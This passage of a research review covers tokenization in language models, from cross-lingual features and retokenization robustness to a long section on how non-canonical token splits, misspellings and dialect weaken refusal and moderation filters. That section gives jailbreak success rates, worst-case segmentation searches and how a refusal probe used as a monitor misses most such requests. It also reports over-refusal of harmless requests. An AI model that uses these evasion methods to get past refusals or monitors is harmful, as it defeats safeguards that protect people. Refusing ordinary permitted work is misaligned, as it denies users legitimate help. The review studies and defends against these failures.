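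This study and Karne's count different features, which is why their results look like opposites. Verma and colleagues exclude an "airport" feature that is active in Hindi, English and Chinese because it has high entropy, while Karne counts every active feature, including that one. Verma's result shows that features which seem to mark a language, such as Hindi, often mark its script. It provides little evidence about whether features for content carry over.

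Cohere Labs Community's *Inside Tiny Aya* reports that in one layer of a model built for more than 70 languages, about 76% of SAE features were universal. Only 6% were specific to a script and 1.4% to a language, and the rest were mixed.

The texts differ too. People write Serbian in Latin letters every day, so real examples are plentiful. Verma and colleagues, who did not include Serbian, used a standard program to convert text to Latin letters, and its output may not match how people type Hindi that way.

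Verma and colleagues argue that the separation is not just an artifact of tokenization, because the overlap stays low in the middle layers, far from the input embeddings. But a difference that starts with the tokens could also persist into those layers. They also argue that a lack of training data is not the cause, since models with 8 and 9 billion parameters translate romanized text well. But a model can translate a script well after seeing far less of it than of the native script. They suggest, but did not test, that features specific to one script could help explain why safety behavior varies between languages.

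The tokenizer affects what researchers can read with the logit lens, a common interpretability method. The method applies a model's output layer to the vectors in earlier layers to show which token each would predict. Gurgurov and colleagues used it on Llama 2 13B while the model converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. Latin-letter pieces of the word, such as "ka" and "va", appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari letters did. They chose this older model for the example because its tokenizer has whole Devanagari characters. Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into bytes, so the logit lens shows fragments that are hard to read.

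## The same text under different segmentations

Instruction-tuned language models can still read most English text split into unusual tokens, but they often lose more ability in other languages. Retokenization, unlike a change of alphabet, leaves the text unchanged, so only the segmentation can cause these losses.

### Twenty English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks. They split the text either into single characters or at random, choosing with equal probability among all the ways to cut the canonical tokens into smaller ones. The table shows how much of its usual score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks:

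| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the text was split into single characters, so it kept 43% of its score. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. OLMo's lead over guessing fell from 60.4 points to 11.4, which means it kept 19% of that lead.

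All three models kept more of their score when they wrote out an answer than when they picked a letter. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models write in canonical tokens even after an oddly split question, so after a few words the most recent text is in a familiar form again. Scores also tended to fall as the number of tokens grew, which fits the evidence that models need more layers to rebuild words from more pieces.

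### Tasks that improve

Some tasks become easier with different tokens. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, whereas people group digits from the right:

| Grouping | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| From the left (canonical) | 849 207 991 3 | 487 727 848 2 |
| From the right | 8 492 079 913 | 4 877 278 482 |

With the canonical grouping, the value of a token depends on the length of the number. Here "849" stands for 849 ten-millions, but at the start of a nine-digit number it would stand for 849 millions. With groups from the right, the last token always counts units, the one before it thousands, and so on. The two numbers can then be added group by group:

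1. 913 + 482 = 1,395, so write 395 and carry 1.
2. 079 + 278 + 1 = 358.
3. 492 + 877 = 1,369, so write 369 and carry 1.
4. 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, which gives 13,369,358,395.

Grouping digits from the right raised Llama's accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2% on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model did better when the tokens lined up with place value, but the experiment doesn't show that it adds group by group.

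Splitting text into single characters also helped Llama count letters (from 66.5% to 73.5%), find words to fit an acronym (49.7% to 57.4%) and choose the right description of a piece of code (68.6% to 82.9%). But Zheng and colleagues designed these tasks to reward attention to spelling. On CUTE, an existing benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, the same splitting lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points.

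### Why base models fail

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, write nonsense when given a prompt split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues compared checkpoints from successive training stages of two model families. At most 32% of the base models' words were among the 10,000 most common in English. When a prompt mentioned hosting guests and asked for a recipe, one reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example instructions and responses.

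To find out what matters in this stage, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model on altered versions of the same data:

| Fine-tuning data | Common words in the output |
|---|---|
| Instructions and responses in a chat format | 79% |
| Instructions and responses with no format between them | 7% |
| Responses cut in two, with the first part in place of the instruction | 18% |

A plain "Question" and "Answer" format also worked, so the model seems to need training in which its reply is a separate turn that answers the text before it.

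Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and tuned models understand the oddly split words but treat them as misspelled. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it misspells words too, while a tuned model has learned to reply fluently to whatever the user writes.

Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B support this to different degrees. When asked to repeat a retokenized word, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%, which is good evidence that both recognise the words. The other test paired a real misspelling in its usual tokens with a correct word in unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, both close to chance. This could be because both words looked misspelled to the models, or because the models were bad at spotting misspellings.

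### How the tolerance emerges

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) provides further evidence that models learn to read unusual tokens before instruction tuning. The researchers gave OLMo 2 7B a Wikipedia passage in non-canonical tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told the model that the two texts were identical. If the model could read the first copy, it should predict the second easily.

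Surprisal on the second copy averaged about 0.06 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 2.5 when the passage appeared alone. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rose from 8% (e^−2.5) to 94% (e^−0.06). Across pretraining checkpoints, the benefit of the retokenized copy kept growing even after the model had mostly stopped improving at predicting the passage alone.

Jain and colleagues also measured how far retokenization moves the model's internal state at the end of a programming prompt:

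displacement = h(retokenized prompt) − h(canonical prompt)

Here h is the vector at the prompt's last token in a given layer. During pretraining, the average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers, though it didn't disappear, and grew in the final layer. Part of that growth may come from a normalisation step that rescales the vector before the final-layer measurement. A probe should therefore have a better chance of working on retokenized text in the middle layers than in the final layer, though the study didn't train any probes.

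The model's success on both retokenized and canonically tokenized programming problems rose slowly during pretraining and jumped with supervised fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that tolerance of retokenization follows general ability and is not a separate skill. The remaining sensitivity occasionally helps, since the model solved a few problems only when their prompts were retokenized, but it solved more problems overall when several answers were sampled from the canonical prompt.

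### Twenty-seven languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the comparison in 27 languages, including English, on six tasks such as school maths, science questions and reading comprehension. They report the relative drop, which is the loss divided by the canonical score:

| Model | Average canonical score | Drop, random segmentation | Drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
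| Qwen3 8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice as large as in the English study. However, the tasks differ, and Ghosh and Jyothi's random segmentations can also join letters across canonical token boundaries.

The results count against the idea that tolerance merely follows ability. Gemma had the highest scores but lost more than Qwen3 when the text was split into single characters. On the maths problems, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all had canonical scores between 44% and 46%, but the drop under random segmentation shrank from 21% to 16%.

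Ghosh and Jyothi argue that losses are larger where the tokenizer already breaks words into many pieces. To test this on the science questions, they fitted a model of the form

log-odds(correct when retokenized) = a + b·C + k·F

where C is 1 if the model answered the canonical version correctly and 0 otherwise, and F is the question's canonical number of tokens per word. In English, k was −1.11. An extra 0.1 tokens per word therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.111, or 0.89. The coefficient was similar in Chinese (−0.97) but much closer to zero in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14).

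This analysis compares questions within one language. Questions with more tokens per word probably also contain rarer words, which could make them harder in ways that C doesn't fully capture. Differences between languages are even harder to explain, and Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of the amount of training text.

The losses could also come from length, since most non-canonical sequences are longer. The researchers therefore repeated the science test using only segmentations of nearly the same length as the canonical one. They report that the losses largely persisted, but their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. With up to 5% more tokens, accuracy fell by an average of about 3 points across 24 languages, ranging from 7.8 points in Hungarian to almost nothing in English and Chinese. Under unrestricted random segmentation, even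 the most robust model lost nearly 7 points. A segmentation of similar length may also leave most tokens unchanged, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the larger loss comes from length.

Retokenization also changes how models represent sentences. Ghosh and Jyothi matched sentences to their translations by comparing the final-layer vectors at each sentence's last token. All three models made more errors with random segmentations. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were less affected by splitting into characters. Jain and colleagues found that displacement in the final layer grows during training, so vectors from the middle layers might match better.

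### Languages with almost no alternatives

Ghosh and Jyothi had to leave Armenian and eight South Asian languages, including Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada and Telugu, out of the main comparison. Qwen3's tokenizer already splits these languages almost into single characters, so there is little left to change. Llama doesn't officially support them, so only Gemma was suitable for the test.

The table shows the typical number of valid segmentations per sentence, along with accuracy on the science questions under canonical and random segmentation:

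| Language | Segmentations, Qwen3 | Segmentations, Gemma 3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 13 | 10^60 | 54.3% → 52.6% | 60.8% → 56.6% |
| Bengali | 3,400 | 10^64 | 57.7% → 52.6% | 65.6% → 53.8% |
| Kannada | 10^9 | 10^54 | 47.4% → 44.1% | 56.7% → 44.6% |
| Telugu | 10^17 | 10^56 | 42.7% → 41.0% | 44.8% → 40.3% |

Many Armenian sentences have only one valid segmentation under Qwen3's tokenizer. This count apparently excludes segmentations that split a character into bytes, which are possible because Qwen3's vocabulary has an entry for every byte. A model tested on only one segmentation would look perfectly robust whatever it had learned. Qwen3's small loss in Gujarati is misleading for the same reason.

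The two tokenizers show how unevenly developers divide a vocabulary among languages. Gemma's tokenizer has enough multi-character Gujarati tokens to split a sentence in about 10^60 ways, while Qwen3's has hardly any. Qwen3 therefore receives nearly every Gujarati prompt as single characters, which happens to English text only in an experiment like this one. Qwen3 has at least trained on such sequences, so they are its normal input in Gujarati.

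### Training on random segmentations

Developers can make a model more tolerant of different segmentations by varying them during training. The idea comes from machine translation, where Taku Kudo proposed subword regularization in 2018. This method draws a new segmentation each time a sentence comes up in training. It uses the Unigram algorithm, which assigns a probability to every token and so can sample likely segmentations more often than unlikely ones.

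Most translation systems used BPE, which produces only one segmentation of each word. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) solved this by making the tokenizer skip merges at random during training, usually with a probability of 10% at each step. With a small vocabulary learned from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the tokenizer normally encodes "lowest" as low + est. If it skips the final merge of "lo" and "w", it produces lo + w + est. After training, the tokenizer goes back to ordinary BPE.

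BPE-dropout improved translation by up to 2.3 points of BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The benefit shrank as training data grew. For English to French, the gain was about 1.5 points with 250,000 sentence pairs. With 16 million pairs, it was about 0.5 points when only the English segmentation varied, and varying both languages made the translations worse. The method also makes training text about 25% longer in tokens.

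*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to language models. The method tokenizes text normally, then repeatedly picks a random token and, if possible, splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. For example, it could split the "est" in "lowest" into "es" and "t". It usually attempts one split for every ten tokens. Because StochasTok needs only the vocabulary, it works with any tokenizer and can be added to a model already trained.

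Sims and colleagues pretrained models with 50 million parameters, then fine-tuned them all on canonical text to answer questions such as which word contains the most n's. The model pretrained with StochasTok became nearly perfect at these questions, while the model pretrained on canonical text did not. The two did about equally well on standard benchmarks. Separately, StochasTok helped a model learn to add long numbers, including numbers split in ways it hadn't seen in training. A short extra round of pretraining with StochasTok was enough to improve GPT-2 on the letter questions.

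### Gains and costs

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training also protects a model against unusual segmentations. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the letter questions. After canonical fine-tuning, it scored 94.0% on canonical text and 29.8 points less on random segmentations. When they fine-tuned it with StochasTok instead, attempting half as many splits as there were tokens, it scored 94.8% on canonical text and 0.5 points less on random segmentations.

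An average over random segmentations can hide much worse cases. When Steger and colleagues searched for the segmentation of each question most likely to cause a wrong answer, the canonically tuned model's accuracy fell to 6.1%. StochasTok is limited here because it can't produce every segmentation. For example, it can't split "revolution" into re + vol + ution, because it splits one token in two at each step and neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. A method that samples evenly from all segmentations with a given number of splits kept accuracy at 69.6% in the same search.

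Models can also adapt to random segmentations without training. When the prompt contained ten solved examples in random segmentations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on randomly segmented letter questions rose from 70.3% to 81.7%. On six other benchmarks the gain was only about 1 to 5 points, and on one of them, accuracy on canonically segmented questions fell by 6 points.

The main cost appears in pretraining. Steger and colleagues pretrained two 50-million-parameter models, one on canonical text and one with attempted splits equal to half the number of tokens:

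| Measure | Canonical pretraining | Random pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, canonical text | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| Perplexity, randomly split text | 474.7 | 30.3 |
| Science questions, canonical text | 37.8% | 33.0% |
| Science questions, randomly split text | 27.2% | 31.2% |

The higher perplexity on canonical text partly reflects the training goal rather than poorer understanding. The model has learned that a word can continue with any of several tokens, so it gives each one less probability. Sims and colleagues saw no comparable loss on benchmarks, probably because they usually split far fewer tokens. Neither group pretrained a large model this way.

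Steger and colleagues recommend varying only the input's segmentation during fine-tuning and keeping the answers canonical. This matches what Provilkov and colleagues found with their largest dataset. This approach also avoids a side effect reported in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, where training on fully retokenized sequences led a model to write non-canonical tokens.

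It is less clear that the benefits carry over to other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, then tested it on the same kind of question in all their languages:

| Training data | Canonical accuracy | Random segmentation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
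| 30 copies, mostly in varied segmentations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning on varied segmentations mainly kept the gap from widening, although they call it an effective remedy for tokenization sensitivity. The relative drop is no smaller than before fine-tuning, and repeating the canonical questions produced most of the gain in accuracy. Steger and colleagues saw a much larger effect because they trained on ten times as many examples and tested on the same English task.

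Training on varied segmentations might also help interpretability tools. In Steger and colleagues' Llama model, this training brought the internal vectors for different splits of the same word closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while canonical fine-tuning did not. A probe trained on canonical text might therefore work on more segmentations, but nobody has tested this on these models. Mild variation may not be enough for refusal, since *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* reports that consistency training seems to need segmentations far from the canonical one.

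## Refusal when the segmentation or spelling changes

A chat model that refuses a harmful request may answer it when the same text is split into different tokens. Training the model to respond the same way to many segmentations removes most of this weakness but makes the model somewhat less accurate. This training also makes refusal more robust to spelling errors.

### Safety training covers less than the model can read

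*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a general explanation for such failures, called mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and the text is more varied, so a model learns to read many unusual forms that its safety training never includes. If a harmful request arrives in one of these forms, the model may understand and follow it without having learned to refuse it.

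"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were leading models at the time. It argued that larger models wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse, since a more capable model can read more unusual forms of text. Safeguards would have to become as sophisticated as the model itself, a requirement it called safety-capability parity.

Most examples of mismatched generalization change the text as well as the tokens. For instance, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that refusal varies across 14 languages. Retokenization is a cleaner test because it changes only the tokens.

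Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) ran this test for *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, using 200 harmful requests and OLMo 2 7B, an open chat model:

| Segmentation of the request | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Canonical | 0% |
| Random, with many extra tokens | 22.8% |
| Worst case found for each request | 40.0% |

The worst case is so much worse than the average because a few splits have a much larger effect than the rest. Wolf and colleagues measured this on harmless sentences with the base version of OLMo. Splitting one token in two typically raised the surprisal of the text that followed by 0.11 nats, and 39% of splits lowered it. But in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into riv + er raised the surprisal by 4.02 nats, which made the expected continuation about 56 times less likely.

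The unsafe rates are probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and only 39 of the 56 "unsafe" answers checked by hand complied with the harmful request. Most of the others were off topic or were refusals. These 56 answers came from an earlier round of tests, which had an error in the chat format. A second judge gave lower rates throughout, such as 13.0% instead of 32.5% for one fine-tuned version of the model. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves.

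### The refusal signal disappears before the topic does

Models can still understand much of what they read in unusual tokens. To find out what happens to refusal, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on OLMo's final layer, at the last token before the reply. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, such as fraud and malware. They trained both on canonical text and applied them unchanged to 63 new harmful requests:

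| Segmentation | Refusal probe accuracy | Topic probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, equally long | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Worst case | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Every request in this test was harmful, so the refusal probe's accuracy is the share of requests it flagged. In the worst case, it flagged 20 of the 63. The topic probe's results in the worst case and on random segmentations differed by only one request, so the segmentations that damage refusal most do little or no extra damage to topic detection.

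The model loses some information about the topic. Always guessing the largest group would give an accuracy of 0.35, so retokenization removed almost half of the probe's advantage over this baseline. The model apparently still represents the topic roughly, and its unsafe answers show that this is often enough to respond to the request.

Conversely, the topic probe can fail while the refusal probe still works. In the earlier round of tests, the researchers also examined segmentations that were especially bad for the topic probe. It failed on 36 of the 49 requests it had previously classified correctly, while the refusal probe still flagged 90% of all 63 requests.

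A safety monitor built on this refusal probe would miss 68% of the worst-case requests, and it would tend to miss the ones that the model answers, so it would be a poor backup for the model's own refusal. In the earlier round, the probe's score on a retokenized request predicted whether the model would comply, with an AUROC of 0.85. Its score on the canonical version was barely better than chance (0.51 to 0.53), so testing requests in their normal tokens doesn't show which ones the model will answer once they are retokenized.

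Wolf and colleagues argue that the refusal signal is absent from the retokenized requests and hasn't just moved to another direction in activation space. Their evidence is that a refitted probe also fails. But they refitted it on canonical text, which for the original model produces the same probe again. A probe trained on retokenized requests would be a better test.

### Adding the refusal direction back

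The part of the model that carries out a refusal still works on retokenized requests. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 retokenized requests that OLMo had answered unsafely and added the refusal direction, computed from canonical text, to the model's residual stream at layer 16. The model then refused 79% of the requests, and unsafe answers fell to 5%. A random direction of the same length produced no refusals and left 92.5% of the answers unsafe.

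So the later layers can still produce a refusal, but the retokenized request doesn't trigger it. The 79% may be inflated, because adding the direction at this strength also made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests in the earlier round. It might have refused some of the 80 requests whatever they asked for. Adding the direction all the time would also be a bad defence, because the model would refuse too many harmless requests.

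### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to inputs that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired each plain request with the same request surrounded by misleading text, then trained the model to answer the second as it had answered the first. On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the compliance rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%.

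The model also became less willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Irpan and colleagues tried another version of the method, which matches the model's residual-stream vectors instead of its replies. It had less effect on safety but made the model less cautious about harmless requests:

| What the training matches | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
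| Replies | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Residual-stream vectors | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Consistency training can spread bad behavior as well as good because the model learns from its own replies. Irpan and colleagues warn that this training could make a model consistently unsafe, so they used only requests that the model had refused in their plain form. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which such training made existing misalignment worse.

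A model trained to ignore misleading text might also learn to ignore text that matters. Retokenization avoids this risk because both versions of the prompt contain exactly the same text. The method that Wolf and colleagues use has three steps:

1. Give a frozen copy of the model a request in canonical tokens and record its reply.
2. Split the request in eight random ways, keeping the chat format and the reply in canonical tokens.
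3. Train the model so that, after each version of the request, it predicts the reply with the same probabilities as the frozen copy did after the canonical one.

The main version measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities as

D = Σⱼ Σᵥ p(v | c, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) · log [ p(v | c, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) / q(v | t, y₁…yⱼ₋₁) ]

Here c is the canonical request, t is a retokenized version of it, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. The frozen copy assigns probability p to each vocabulary entry v, and the model in training assigns it q. D is zero when p and q match at every position. An alternative is to compare residual-stream vectors at the end of the prompt.

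No one has to write refusals for this training, since the frozen copy already refuses harmful requests in canonical tokens.

### Why the reply stays canonical

Wolf and colleagues prove two propositions about which part of the text to retokenize. The word "lowest" can illustrate both. It has nine tokenizations under the fourteen-entry vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest".

Suppose the correct reply is always "lowest", but training picks one of the nine tokenizations at random each time. Even a perfect model can't know which one comes next. The best it can do is give each a probability of 1/9, so its loss can't fall below ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, although it knows the word with certainty. In general,

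lowest possible loss = lowest possible loss on the text itself + H(segmentation | text)

where H is the entropy of the random segmentation. Retokenizing the reply therefore raises the minimum loss.

If "lowest" is in the prompt and the reply keeps its canonical tokenization, splitting the prompt at random neither adds nor removes information about the reply. A perfect model would predict the reply equally well from all nine versions of the prompt, so the minimum loss is H(reply | prompt), the same as in ordinary training.

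The measurements agree with the first proposition. StochasTok splits tokens in both prompts and replies, and at its strongest setting it reduced OLMo's unsafe answers to 4.5%. But at that setting 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical, and at two weaker settings the share was 84% and 92%. When only the prompt's segmentation varied, the share stayed below 0.1%.

The second proposition shows that, in principle, a model can be robust to retokenized prompts without losing accuracy. But it describes the best possible model, which a real training run may not reach, and the actual runs did lose accuracy.

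### How much the training helps

Wolf and colleagues looked for the worst segmentations separately for each fine-tuned version of OLMo. They also measured how often each version refused safe requests that look unsafe:

| Training | Unsafe answers, worst-case segmentation | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, mild setting | 20.5% | 10.8% |
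| Ordinary fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, matching probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, matching vectors | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Consistency, harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as consistency training against altered segmentation. In this run, the model with ordinary fine-tuning refused more safe requests than the one with consistency training, but in two other runs it refused only 9% to 11% of them.

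The last row shows that the training data needs to include harmful requests. Training on harmless prompts alone removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer vectors for retokenized harmful requests and those for their canonical versions, but the refusal probe still flagged only a third of the worst-case requests. Perhaps the remaining distance includes most of the difference that affects refusal.

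When the training data included harmful requests, the original probe worked again without retraining. It flagged 92% of worst-case requests after the model learned to match probabilities, and 98% after it learned to match vectors. The refusal signal was therefore still present along its original direction. The probe probably wasn't just flagging everything, which would also score well on this test, because the model's refusal of safe requests hardly changed.

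The training also has to include segmentations far from the canonical one. When the training splits made prompts 1.28 times as long in tokens, 16.5% of answers remained unsafe, compared with 2.0% when they made prompts 3.62 times as long.

Extra segmentations of the same prompts can't replace different prompts. When Wolf and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, to match probabilities using an eighth of the training prompts, the unsafe rate was 6.0%. Adding more segmentations of those prompts to make up for the missing ones raised the unsafe rate to 20.6%. Training that matched vectors, both at the end of the prompt and along the reply, was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

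Matching probabilities helped less on unfamiliar kinds of requests. It reduced Llama's unsafe rate from 39.4% to 2.2% on 200 test requests from the same collection as the harmful training requests, although the two sets don't overlap. On requests from a different collection, the rate fell only from 32.4% to 16.1%.

### Accuracy costs and other limits

Every fine-tuned model became less accurate. The table shows the change in percentage points on tests of general knowledge, school maths and following instructions:

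| Model | What the training matches | Knowledge | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Vectors at the end of the prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Vectors at the end of the prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Vectors there and in the reply | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
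| Gemma 3 4B | Probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Vectors at the end of the prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Vectors there and in the reply | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

The losses for OLMo are modest, but a developer would probably not accept some of the other losses. Llama also became unstable when trained to match vectors only at the end of the prompt. About 24% of its replies to normally tokenized harmful requests were broken text, such as a single repeated token.

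Robustness to changes in segmentation doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks. On OLMo, matching probabilities raised the success rate from 65.5% to about 82% for an attack that adds text to the request. Matching vectors at the end of the prompt lowered the rate on all three models. This is surprising because Irpan and colleagues found that matching replies protected better against jailbreaks than matching vectors. The two studies used different attacks and shared only one model, Gemma 3 4B. Wolf and colleagues also had the advantage of training on prompts with identical text.

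Wolf and colleagues ran the probing and steering experiments only on OLMo 2 7B, so the evidence about refusal inside the model comes from just one of the three models. All three are small by current standards.

Altered segmentation is a threat only where users can choose the token IDs, as with open models and some APIs. A service that accepts only text tokenizes it itself, so the model always receives canonical tokens. A service that accepts IDs could decode them to text and encode it again before passing it to the model. Spelling errors are harder to avoid because re-encoding preserves them.

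### Spelling errors

A single wrong letter can change several tokens. With the small vocabulary above, "lowest" is low + est, but the misspelling "lowist" becomes low + i + s + t. Dropping a whole word only removes its tokens. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that introducing random errors in a given share of characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping the same share of words.

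The effect also depends on the tokenizer. Tao and colleagues tested nine models that turn sentences into vectors. As they dropped more words, the models' performance declined at nearly the same rate, with an average spread of 2.2%, compared with 14.2% for character errors. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because one error can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. Even when the tokens changed by the same amount, removing an important word affected a sentence's vector more than misspelling one, so the effect doesn't depend only on how many tokens change.

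Neither of these studies measured refusal. Wolf and colleagues did, by replacing eight random characters in each of their 200 harmful requests and encoding the result normally:

| Training of OLMo 2 7B | Unsafe answers to misspelled requests |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Consistency, matching probabilities | 0.0% |
| Consistency, matching vectors | 1.0% |
| Consistency, harmless prompts only | 26.5% |

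The models had seen no added misspellings during consistency training, so learning to handle unusual segmentations must have helped with spelling errors too. This fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat oddly split words as misspelled ones. It also suggests that broken-up tokens cause much of the harm that misspellings do to refusal. However, the experiment can't rule out that the training strengthened refusal of this kind of request more generally.

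Refusal of ordinary misspelled instructions stayed the same, so the models weren't simply refusing everything that was misspelled. But refusal of safe requests that look unsafe rose by 6.4 percentage points. These figures are rough because the researchers detected refusals by their opening phrases and missed 7% to 30% of them at this level of noise.

Training on noisy text can also help. Tao and colleagues improved accuracy on noisy text by up to 19% this way without reducing accuracy on clean text. Another option is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the model. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for flagging words that are rare, surprising or split into unusually many pieces, and replacing each with a common word at most two edits away. Such a system could easily change correct names or dialect words, so it also needs testing on clean text.

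### Dialect and wording

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that writing in a dialect acts as a "dialect jailbreak" that makes models refuse less. Their data don't support this as a general claim about safety. They asked two models to complete 2,219 harmless sentence fragments from Wikipedia, changing only the instruction in front of each fragment. One model, Qwen3-VL 8B, never refused. The other, Gemma 3 12B, gave these numbers of evasive replies:

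| Instruction | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Standard English | 95 |
| African American Vernacular English | 116 |
| Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore | 16 |
| Standard English, with the user described as a Black man | 630 |

Compared with plain standard English, Singlish reduced evasive replies, but African American Vernacular English slightly increased them. The large reduction that Haq and Saldías describe comes mainly from comparing dialect with a stated identity. Nearly 98% of failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit refusals. A dialect instruction changes words and grammar as well as tokens, and the study used only one instruction per dialect. It therefore provides little evidence about segmentation or harmful requests.

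Refusal can depend on wording even when the tokens are normal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that safety training made models refuse harmless phrases that resembled harmful training requests. For example, models refused a question about how to legally get documents from an office filing cabinet. They refused less often as the researchers reworded the harmless phrases to be less like the training requests. So when a change of spelling or dialect also changes the wording, the tokenizer may not be the reason a model refuses less.

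### Moderation filters

Many services also use moderation classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful messages. These can miss respelled words too. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the gaming platform who respelled blocked words and got some past its chat filter.

*LionGuard 2* (2025) presents a classifier built for Singapore and tests it on Singlish messages with random changes to spelling, punctuation and capitalization. The classifier's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation system fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The previous version of LionGuard improved from 58.4 to 64.2. The comparison doesn't show how much of OpenAI's drop was due to tokenization, because the systems differ in many other ways.

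A filter can use tokenization to detect disguised text, such as text in a simple cipher. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by measuring the average number of characters per token. BPE learns long tokens for common strings, so disguised text breaks into shorter ones. In the paper's example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English and 294 in disguise, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. With a cutoff between 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the tokenizer, the method separated about 20,000 English prompts from 100,000 disguised versions with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy.

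This filter probably wouldn't catch a request with a few typos, because most of the request's tokens would still be normal. It also mistakes ordinary Chinese and Arabic for disguised text, since tokenizers often use short tokens for these languages too. Zychlinski and Kainan address this by encoding each prompt a second time with GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits many Chinese and Arabic characters into bytes. If they find such splits, they treat the prompt as ordinary text in another script. They did not test disguised text in those scripts.

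## Refusal across languages, and how much the tokenizer explains

Chat models often comply with harmful requests in Yoruba or Tajik that they would refuse in English. Fragmentation is one possible cause, since tokenizers usually split words in these languages into more tokens. But the training data also contains much less text in these languages, and most safety training is in English. The published controls are too weak to separate these three explanations, although the evidence points more towards training than towards the tokenizer.

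### The size of the gap

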